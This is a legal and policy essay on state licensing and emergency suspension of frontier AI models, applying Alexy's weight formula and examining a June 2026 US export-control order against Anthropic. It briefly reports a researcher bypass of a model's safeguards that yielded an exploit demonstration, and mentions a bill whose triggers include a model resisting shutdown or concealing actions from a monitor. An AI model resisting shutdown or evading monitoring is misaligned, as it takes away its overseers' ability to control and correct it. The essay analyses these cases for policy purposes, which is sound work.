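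In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the US Supreme Court said that lawmakers may rely on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence". Anyone challenging a law must rule out every conceivable justification for it. American judges would therefore probably uphold a licensing law for AI even if Congress had little more than conjecture to support it, whereas the EU court would not let ministers ban an antibiotic on conjecture.

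A developer would have better arguments on narrower grounds. Judges examine restrictions on speech much more strictly, though courts have not settled how far that protection extends to AI models and their output. An agency applying the law must also give reasons supported by the evidence before it, or a court can overturn its decision as arbitrary. Congress can also write a necessity test into a law, as it did when it told the EPA to regulate chemicals by the least burdensome adequate means.

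### Putting the balance into numbers

In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy (2003) tries to make balancing more orderly by grading both the interference with a right and the harm it prevents as light, moderate or serious. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, for example, treated compulsory health warnings on tobacco as a light interference with the producers' freedom. Since the danger to smokers was serious, the court found the warnings clearly justified.

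Alexy gives these grades the values 1, 2 and 4 and combines them in a "weight formula". He puts the restricted right on the top of the fraction. If we put public safety there instead, so that a higher score favours the state, the formula is

score = (*I*₁ × *W*₁ × *R*₁) ÷ (*I*₂ × *W*₂ × *R*₂).

- *I*₁ is how serious the harm to the public would be if the state did not act, and *I*₂ is how seriously the measure interferes with the developer's freedom.
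- *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the abstract weights of public safety and the developer's freedom, which do not depend on the facts of the case. The right to life, for example, has a greater abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes.
- *R*₁ is how reliable the evidence is that the harm would follow without the measure, and *R*₂ is how reliable the evidence is that the measure would restrict the developer. Reliable evidence counts as 1, plausible evidence as 1/2, and a claim that is merely not evidently false as 1/4.

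The state may act if the score is above 1 but not if it is below 1. At exactly 1, the two sides are equal, and Alexy leaves the choice to the legislature.

*R*₁ and *R*₂ reflect Alexy's second law of balancing, which is that the graver an interference with a right, the more certain its factual basis must be. The German court had applied a similar idea to licensing in 1958. Bavarian officials could refuse a licence for a new pharmacy if the area already had enough pharmacies. The court held that the state could keep out a qualified pharmacist on such grounds only to prevent grave dangers that were demonstrable or highly probable.

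Now suppose that a frontier model threatens serious harm (4), that the evidence for this is plausible (1/2), and that any measure would certainly restrict the developer (1). If the abstract weights are equal, they cancel out. A licence requirement, classed as a moderate interference (2), then scores

(4 × 1/2) ÷ (2 × 1) = 1.

The table gives the scores for two other measures and for weaker and stronger evidence.

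| Measure | Interference | Claim not evidently false (1/4) | Plausible evidence (1/2) | Reliable evidence (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Light (1) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Licence | Moderate (2) | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Suspension | Serious (4) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

On plausible evidence, the state may require registration but may not suspend the model. A licence requirement results in a tie, so the legislature may decide whether to impose one, which fits a principle that permits intervention without demanding it. With reliable evidence, every score doubles, so the licence requirement clearly passes and suspension becomes a tie.

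### When the developer weakens the state's evidence

These scores conflict with precaution, because uncertainty about the harm weakens the state's case even when the developer caused that uncertainty. Suppose a developer's private tests show reliably that its model could do serious harm. If it discloses the tests, a licence scores 2 and a suspension scores 1. If it hides them and outsiders have only plausible evidence, the scores fall to 1 and 1/2, so hiding the best evidence for a suspension protects the developer from one.

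The state could instead rely on the fact that the developer has not shown the risk to be acceptable. It can be certain of this even if it cannot prove that the model would cause a disaster, so *R*₁ rises to 1. But exposing people to a risk that nobody has checked is less serious than the disaster itself. If we class the exposure as moderate, the licence scores (2 × 1) ÷ (2 × 1) = 1, as before. The state's position improves only if being at a developer's mercy is itself a serious harm, as some republicans might argue.

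A better answer is to deny a developer the benefit of doubt that it created by hiding evidence. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), New York's highest court refused to let a teenager inherit from the grandfather he had poisoned, although the will was valid. On the same reasoning, a regulator could set *R*₁ at 1 for whatever danger the hidden tests would have measured. The licence would again score 2, so the developer would gain nothing by withholding the results. To avoid acting on conjecture, the regulator should need some independent sign of danger before using this presumption, which should end when the developer produces the results.

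An honest developer with an intrinsically opaque model is not hiding any results, so *R*₁ should stay at 1/2. But the developer chose to create the risk, so the state can fairly make it pay for research that might reduce the uncertainty, and refuse it the benefit of the doubt when a licence scores exactly 1. That choice is not evidence that the model is more dangerous, so it does not by itself justify a suspension.

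Because every inventor creates some uncertainty, this argument should apply only when there is at least plausible evidence of serious harm. A developer also should not bear the burden of uncertainty that the state causes. If officials have the test results but lack the staff to read them, the state should hire more staff or get outside help.

### Are the numbers arbitrary?

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas complained that judges have no rational standards for balancing, so they do it "arbitrarily or unreflectively". Alexy replies that judges' grades aren't arbitrary, because judges give reasons that other people can examine and dispute. He cites a German case in which a satirical magazine called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". The officer had won damages, which the Constitutional Court considered a serious interference with free expression. The court rejected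 damages for "born Murderer" because the magazine had given other people similarly silly labels, but upheld them for "cripple" because the word humiliated him.

Such reasons may show that a suspension is worse than a licence requirement, but not that it is twice as bad. The exact numbers matter, even with the evidence kept at 1/2. The licence scores 3/4 and fails if light, moderate and serious count as 1, 2 and 3, but it scores 1.5 and passes if they count as 1, 3 and 9. Registration passes and suspension fails on all three scales, so those results are more trustworthy than the one for the licence.

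Alexy accepts that the law does not allow exact measurement, and uses the numbers to illustrate the structure of an argument. But he also reasons backwards from the German court's decision to uphold a ban on cannabis on evidence it considered only plausible. He infers that the ban must have been no more than a moderate interference, since otherwise it would have failed. Someone who considers criminal punishment for using cannabis a serious interference could use a 4 instead and conclude that the court was wrong, and the formula provides no basis for choosing between the two views.

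Petersen's *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* (2013) argues that these criticisms matter in practice only if there is a convincing alternative to balancing, and Borowski's *On Apples and Oranges* agrees. If courts stopped after asking whether a measure is necessary, a state could shut down a widely used model to prevent a trivial harm, provided that nothing milder would prevent it. Some comparison of burdens and benefits seems unavoidable, and the formula at least requires officials to state separately how bad the harm would be and how good their evidence is.

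### Catastrophes on a scale of 1 to 4

Because the scale stops at 4, a fire that kills ten people and a pandemic that kills millions could both count as "serious". Merely plausible evidence can therefore never justify a serious interference, since the highest possible score is (4 × 1/2) ÷ (4 × 1) = 1/2. Even the EU's antibiotics ban would fail unless we treated the evidence as reliable, or treated the interference as moderate, perhaps on the grounds that Pfizer had many other products to sell.

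Alexy also offers a finer scale with nine grades, each worth twice the one below, from 1 to 256. A suspension might count as 64, the lowest of the three serious grades. If it does, and a catastrophe counts as 256, plausible evidence gives a score of 2 and the state may suspend the model. On the same evidence, a permanent ban on all frontier AI scores 1/2 and fails if the ban counts as 256.

The finer scale creates the opposite problem. The lowest value for evidence is still 1/4, so the same suspension reaches a score of 1 on a claim that is merely not evidently false. If we added a grade of a million for human extinction, any far-fetched story about extinction could justify almost any measure. The *Pfizer* rule helps because it requires officials to discard conjectures before weighing.

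The formula also has no separate variable for the probability of harm, which is different from the reliability of the evidence. A regulator may have excellent evidence that the chance of an accident is one in a million. To account for that low probability, the regulator would have to treat the harm as less serious. For a catastrophe caused by AI, this requires a probability estimate that nobody can yet make with much confidence.

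### Temporary and gradual measures

A longer suspension is a more serious interference. A two-week suspension might count as moderate, so it would score 1 on the original scale if the evidence is plausible, and the legislature could allow it. If the suspension lasts a year, it becomes serious and the score drops to 1/2 unless officials have found better evidence by then, which a time limit makes them check.

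Milder measures can supply the evidence needed to justify stronger ones. An order to disclose test results burdens a developer about as little as registration does, so plausible evidence of danger is enough to justify it. If the results confirm the danger, the state can justify a licence requirement more easily. If they are reassuring, it may need to do nothing more. But the state doesn't always have to start with the mildest measure. For example, if a model is already attacking hospitals, a disclosure order would not protect patients.

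A fixed expiry date would let a developer that is hiding something wait out the intervention. The time limit should therefore stop running while the developer withholds evidence, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may suspend its licensing deadlines when an applicant is at fault. An honest developer that cannot explain its model could still end the suspension, for example by showing that outsiders have tried and failed to defeat its safeguards, or by accepting a licence for a narrower use.

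Temporary measures can also become permanent. The EU described its 1998 antibiotics ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider after more research. Instead, it banned all the remaining antibiotic growth promoters from 2006. That may well have been the right decision, but Pfizer never regained this market.

Pfizer also had to wait more than three and a half years for a final judgment. In the meantime, according to the Court of First Instance's *Press Release* (1999), the court's president ruled that economic interests could not outweigh the need to protect public health. An AI model might be obsolete long before such a case ended. A developer under an emergency order, like the one against Anthropic in June 2026, therefore needs a review within days or weeks by someone other than the officials who issued the order.

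## Emergency suspension and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

Officials sometimes need to stop a dangerous activity before they have time to hear the company's side. Laws on reactors, medicines and chemicals let them do this, but also specify who may give the order and how the company can challenge it.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | The company's right to be heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately effective order to a US nuclear licensee | Public health, safety or interest requires it, or the licensee broke the rules wilfully | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Hearing afterwards, and a quick challenge to the immediate effect |
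| Suspension of a US drug approval | Imminent hazard to public health | The health secretary | Expedited hearing afterwards |
| Prohibition under the Seveso III Directive | Seriously deficient safety measures, or a missing report | The national authority | Appeal under national law |
| Court action against a US industrial chemical | Imminent and unreasonable risk of serious or widespread injury | A federal judge, at the request of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | In court, normally before the order |
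| Emergency suspension of a US pesticide | Imminent hazard, too urgent for a hearing first | The head of the EPA | Expedited hearing afterwards |

In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down at once after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed shut for about two years. A company that receives such an order can ask an agency judge to put it on hold on the grounds that it rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The NRC's staff must then show they had trustworthy information that would convince a reasonably cautious person.

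The health secretary may not delegate the emergency power over drugs to the FDA, which helps keep its use rare. Under the FDA's rules, a hazard can count as imminent before it has hurt anyone. In 1977 Secretary Joseph Califano used the power against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal buildup of lactic acid in the blood, but he left the drug on sale for about 90 more days so that patients could change treatment.

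The Seveso rules also let authorities stop a plant merely because its operator has not submitted the required report, a power very close to the general principle.

The EPA needs a court order to stop an industrial chemical in an emergency, but a separate law lets it act alone against pesticides. In August 2024 it suspended the weedkiller Dacthal because exposure during pregnancy could harm the fetus. It was the agency's first emergency suspension of a pesticide in almost 40 years. The EPA had told the manufacturer in 2013 to supply more than 20 studies by 2016, but a crucial thyroid study did not arrive until 2022. If the agency had enforced that deadline, it might not have needed the emergency suspension.

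### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against uses such as hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it, for cyber defence.

On Friday evening Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes it as requiring a licence "until further notice" before any foreign national could access either model. The requirement covered people in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's staff. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it disabled both models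 for everyone that night.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter. In such a letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). According to the National Law Review, Lutnick's letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

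It is unclear whether the law allowed this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted foreigners of every nationality. The letter also did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

Answering a foreigner's prompt may not count as an export at all. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. An engineer who can copy a model's weights probably receives technology in this sense, but a customer sees only the model's answers. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

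The Commerce Department could reply that foreign laboratories can extract much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. But under the same rules, giving a foreigner the machine-readable version of a program is not a release, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein thinks the department had a plausible legal basis, but he notes that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The House would have had little reason to pass it if existing law clearly covered such access.

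The letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The members asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and what would end the restrictions.

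On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes some sense, because the government was relying on limits on who could use the model rather than on the model's refusals.

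The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. The Indian Express (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

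Anthropic therefore got its models back on conditions that the state could enforce by withdrawing permission, much like a licence. Yet Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) points out that an executive order earlier in June had declared that the government was not creating a licensing regime for AI.

### How serious was the bypass?

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the model identified several software flaws for the researchers and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The two sides disagree about how dangerous this was and what happened next.

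David Sacks, previously the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the government's version of events. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that the bypass made possible the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused. The warning came from Amazon, which had little reason to exaggerate because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

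Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (12 June 2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. It later tested eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. A security researcher who reviewed the findings, quoted in R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*, said the Amazon team had asked what "normal defenders would ask AI".

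Neither account is complete. The government has not published evidence that the bypass produced anything like a weapon. Anthropic's comparison suggests that the results in Amazon's report were unremarkable, but it does not show what a determined attacker could have obtained from Fable 5 with the same technique. Anthropic says that government researchers tested its safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong, but this is Anthropic's summary of their view. Anthropic's statements of 12 and 30 June do not address the claim that it had refused a request to fix or withdraw the model.

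The government may also have had another reason for the order. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That report had a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with the company. If the report is true, it would explain better than the bypass does why the order covered Mythos 5 and why it focused on foreigners.

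At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences, but BIS can issue an "is informed" letter without their approval, even when, as in this case, it takes a product away from users worldwide.

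### Was the order proportionate?

Preventing cyberattacks is a legitimate aim, but Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon led critics to suspect that the government also wanted to punish the company.

The order was partly suitable for that aim. Both models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled, so switching them off stopped people from using them. But if weaker models could find the same flaws, an attacker could use one of those instead. The order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, and CEPA argues that this hurt cyber defenders. The reported bypass got around safeguards that Mythos 5 mostly did not have, so it was no reason to suspend Mythos 5.

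The order does worse on necessity, because the eventual solution was much milder. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The government could have given Anthropic a few days to train the classifier and told it to refuse all security-related requests in the meantime. It could also have drawn up its list of trusted users for Mythos 5 on the first day instead of the fourteenth. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused to act voluntarily, the government had good grounds for a binding order, but the order could still have been narrower.

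The result of the balancing test depends on how one counts the harm. On Alexy's original scale, a serious interference scores 1/2 and fails if the threatened harm is serious but the evidence for it is only plausible. The order is a serious interference because it suspends, with no end date, a product that Anthropic says has hundreds of millions of users, so it fails on those assumptions. Hoefer distinguishes two ways of deciding when a model is dangerous enough to control. If officials count only what the model adds to the abilities attackers already have, and weaker models can do the same things, the harm prevented is light (1) and the score drops to 1/8. If they count any dangerous ability, the harm stays serious, and reliable evidence would raise the score to 1, a tie.

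Hoefer thinks critics underrate the case for controlling any dangerous ability, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that officials could call dangerous, so this approach would let them suspend almost any model. Anthropic admits that somebody will probably find a much broader way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Reddie (2026) agrees in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that no developer can make a model impossible to misuse. A rule that any bypass justifies a suspension would therefore be close to a ban on frontier models.

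Based on the public evidence, a brief restriction on Fable 5's security work looks defensible, while an open-ended suspension of both models looks excessive. Unpublished evidence could change this assessment, particularly if the report about China was accurate.

### When the state withholds its reasons

Premise 3 is about developers that do not show their evidence, but in this case the state was more secretive than the developer. Before the launch, Anthropic let the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations test Fable's safeguards for weaknesses. It also gave the government a preview of the model, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The government then stopped both models without giving written reasons.

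Officials had good reason not to publish the technique, because that could have helped attackers. But they could have sent the evidence to Anthropic in confidence, and Anthropic needed it to fix the problem. If a developer refuses to share its results even confidentially, people may suspect that the results are bad. The same reasoning suggests that the government's case may have been weak, although officials might have been protecting an intelligence source.

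Sharing tests before launch does not prove that a model is safe, so the state was entitled to reconsider when it received new evidence. But premise 2 requires that the developer know what it has to show. Anthropic could not answer a concern that nobody had properly described to it, and the letter did not specify what evidence would end the suspension.

The order also affected other companies. Kessler told the House hearing that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the government's voluntary process for sharing models before release. OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, CNA reported. Sam Altman accepted extensive safety testing but said he didn't like "the government picking the customers".

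### A judge or an official?

Days before the order, Dario Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Under the draft bill Anthropic took to Congress later in the year, Commerce Department officials could not shut down a model themselves even if they determined that the danger was imminent, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

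The department would have had to persuade a federal judge that Fable 5 posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or of more than $1 billion of damage. A few software flaws and one exploit that weaker models could reproduce would almost certainly not have met that standard, so the models would have stayed available unless the government had much stronger evidence.

Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the secretary of homeland security act without court approval, but only after a "covered incident", such as a model resisting a shutdown or concealing its actions from a monitor. Researchers do not cause such an incident by persuading a model to bypass its safeguards, and the bill also excludes structured testing. So on the known facts, the bill would not have allowed the June order either.

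If there had been such an incident, the order would have had to be proportionate to it. Anthropic could have petitioned the secretary within 48 hours, and the secretary would have had five days to respond. The model would have stayed off in the meantime, and no response would have counted as a refusal. Anthropic could also have asked a federal appeals court to review the order. The secretary would have had to explain the decision to Congress, which Lutnick's letter did not do.

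Going to a judge first leaves a dangerous model running while the court decides. Letting an official act first keeps a safe model switched off until somebody corrects the mistake. To compare the costs, let *q* be the probability that the danger is real, *D* the daily damage a dangerous model would do, and *S* the daily cost of suspending a safe one. If the court needs *d* days and a review of the official's order needs *r* days, and both reach the right answer, the expected costs are

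- judge first: *q* × *D* × *d*
- official first: (1 − *q*) × *S* × *r*.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, that a dangerous model would do $500 million of damage a day, and that suspending a safe one costs $50 million a day. If a court takes three days to decide, going to a judge first has an expected cost of $150 million. Letting an official suspend the model first has an expected cost of $315 million if the review takes seven days, the longest the AI Kill Switch Act allows for a petition and a response, and $810 million if it takes 18 days, as long as the June controls lasted. But if a dangerous model would do $5 billion of damage a day, the expected cost of waiting three days for a judge rises to $1.5 billion, and letting the official act first is cheaper even with an 18-day review.

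A compromise could reduce both costs. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) suggested that the government might be able to act at once against an imminent catastrophe, with the measure lapsing after a set period unless a court upheld it. The draft bill does not seem to have kept this option. In the first example, an official could stop the model immediately and a judge could review the order within three days. A dangerous model would then do no further damage, and a wrongful suspension would last three days instead of seven, so the expected cost would be $135 million.

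Stopping the model first and going to court within three days has a lower expected loss than waiting for the judge whenever *q* is above 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is *D* divided by *S*. This is the same threshold as for granting a licence, and here it is 9.1%. If the danger is less likely than that, the government should go to the judge first.

Judges can make mistakes too, especially with only three days to understand technical evidence that experts dispute. Officials might also issue one short order after another, so each renewal should require new evidence. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had a hearing by about 15 June, and the government would have had to show a judge its evidence, in private if necessary.

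## Objections to giving the state a licensing power

Someone could accept all five premises and still oppose government licensing of AI developers. A licensing law might violate freedom of speech, and the officials who ran it might end up serving the largest companies or the president. Dangerous work might also move to countries without such a law.

### Is a licence a prior restraint?

A prior restraint stops people from publishing something, instead of punishing them afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment, so a law requiring permission to publish a model would be hard to defend if a model counts as speech.

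The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption software much like weapons, and officials told Daniel Bernstein, then a mathematics student, that he needed a licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to exchange ideas, as mathematicians use equations. It rejected the licensing rules because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and did not let applicants challenge a refusal in court. The decision isn't binding, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed its rules before they ruled.

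Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but required a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is speech, but said judges must also consider what the code does when a computer runs it. Under this approach, the state can regulate what a program does if the regulation serves an important purpose and does not restrict much more speech than necessary.

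Mark and Scher apply these cases to AI. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not a model's weights, because nobody uses trillions of numbers to tell another person something. Intrinsic opacity helps the state's case, since weights that nobody can read are hard to describe as communication between people.

A model's answers are harder to exclude from First Amendment protection, because they consist of words and the amendment protects readers as well as speakers. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office for any foreign communist propaganda addressed to them. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat what people write with a model as those people's own speech, without giving the model any rights.

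The few rulings so far roughly fit this view. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The parties later settled. In August 2025 a judge in California struck down a state law against deceptive AI-made election content because it restricted people's political speech.

### Dangerous knowledge and the burden of proof

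In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small American magazine, planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author had pieced the design together without access to secret files, but the Atomic Energy Act treats such information as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article. He accepted that the article would not let an amateur build a bomb, but feared it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. About six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information, and the government dropped the case before a higher court ruled.

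The judge in the hydrogen bomb case knew what the weapon could do, but Mark and Scher point out that nobody has shown that AI can cause comparable destruction. The state would therefore struggle to justify blocking AI research papers under the standard from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, which requires "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They think a licence for releasing models is easier to defend, because courts accept some licensing schemes for speech if they include safeguards.

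Those safeguards come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A Baltimore cinema owner had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted they would have approved it. The Supreme Court said a state could require advance approval of films only if:

- the censor had to prove in court that the law did not protect the film;
- the censor had to approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time; and
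- the court would then decide promptly.

Later cases also require clear standards for granting or refusing permission.

The first safeguard contradicts premise 2, which puts the burden of persuasion on the developer. If *Freedman* applied to AI, a regulator with inconclusive evidence about an opaque model would have to let the developer release it.

But *Freedman* does not apply to every licence. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city could require permits for large events in its parks without these safeguards, because the permits had nothing to do with what people said there. Similarly, a licence that depends on whether thieves could steal a model, or whether the model could escape from a test environment, has nothing to do with what the model says. A test of whether the model will explain how to make a biological weapon does depend on the content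 of its answers, so a court might apply strict scrutiny, under which the state must show that a rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

Mark and Scher think a well-drafted approval law could survive even that. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group to teach peaceful dispute resolution to terrorist organisations. The government did not have to show that an attack was imminent. They expect the risk of biological weapons to persuade judges more than the risk of loss of control, which may seem too abstract.

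A cautious legislature could require the developer to supply the evidence and the state to justify any refusal to allow publication. That would give up part of premise 2 for open weights, where a mistake is hardest to undo. A licence to run the company would be easier to defend, since most of its conditions would concern security and testing.

Disclosure rules raise a related objection, because the First Amendment also limits the state's power to make people speak. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government has generally been able to require businesses to state uncontroversial facts about what they sell, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. In 2024 an appeals court blocked California from making social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech, because the reports required opinions on disputed subjects. But in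 March 2026 a federal judge refused xAI's request to suspend a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. A rule that developers report test results should be easier to defend than a rule that they publish an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which is closer to an opinion.

### Will the largest companies write the rules?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually get the regulation they want, and that it mainly benefits them. Suppose a rule costs each of 200 million customers $1 a year and earns five companies an extra $40 million each. Hardly any customer will spend a day fighting it, but each company can afford a team of lobbyists. Stigler thought established firms especially wanted the state to keep out new competitors. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any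 new major airlines since its creation in 1938.

In 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI models, and critics suspected he wanted to hold back smaller rivals. In 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", which the company denied.

A rule can favour large companies whatever their motives. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 40% for one earning $50 million. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites shared data with about 15% fewer technology suppliers, and the market for those suppliers became more concentrated, with Google gaining share.

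Still, large developers sometimes resist rules that only they would have to follow. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

A size threshold solves much of the problem for small rivals, because a start-up would pay nothing until it could afford to comply. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest basing the threshold on a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing, and they count only five to ten American firms at the frontier. But the companies above the threshold could still lobby the regulator, and a small group can organise a campaign more easily than a large one.

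### When the regulator relies on the company's knowledge

A regulator can also come to depend on a company without any lobbying, because the company knows more. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets authorised employees of aircraft makers do much of its checking. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion to do all of this work itself.

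Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing first told the FAA that MCAS could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. It later raised this to 2.5 degrees, and important FAA officials did not find out. One faulty sensor could trigger the software. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

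Congressional investigators found in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. The investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's request.

MCAS was ordinary software, so an independent engineer with Boeing's files could have worked out what it would do. An AI regulator might have every file and still need the developer's staff to design the tests and interpret the results. Those staff would only partly understand the model themselves, so the regulator could struggle to tell an honest mistake from a self-serving one. This danger is greater for more opaque models, though their opacity is also the reason for wanting a licence.

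The state can reduce this dependence by choosing the auditors itself. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose among licensed verifiers, which is closer to the system that failed in Gujarat. Random assignment would be an improvement, although a judgement about an AI model is much harder to recheck than a chimney reading.

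How a regulator is funded also matters. The US Office of Thrift Supervision depended on fees from the banks it supervised, and some banks could choose a different regulator. The mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the office in 2007 and nearly collapsed within a year. Congress later abolished the office. An AI regulator could still charge fees, but the law should set the amount, and developers should not be able to take their fees to a more lenient agency.

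### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The opposite danger is that officials use their power against a company that displeases the government. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. From autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

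The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that on 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The designation would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security, while using the Act would treat it as essential to national security. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

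The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the laws differ.

| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply-chain security law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
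| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |

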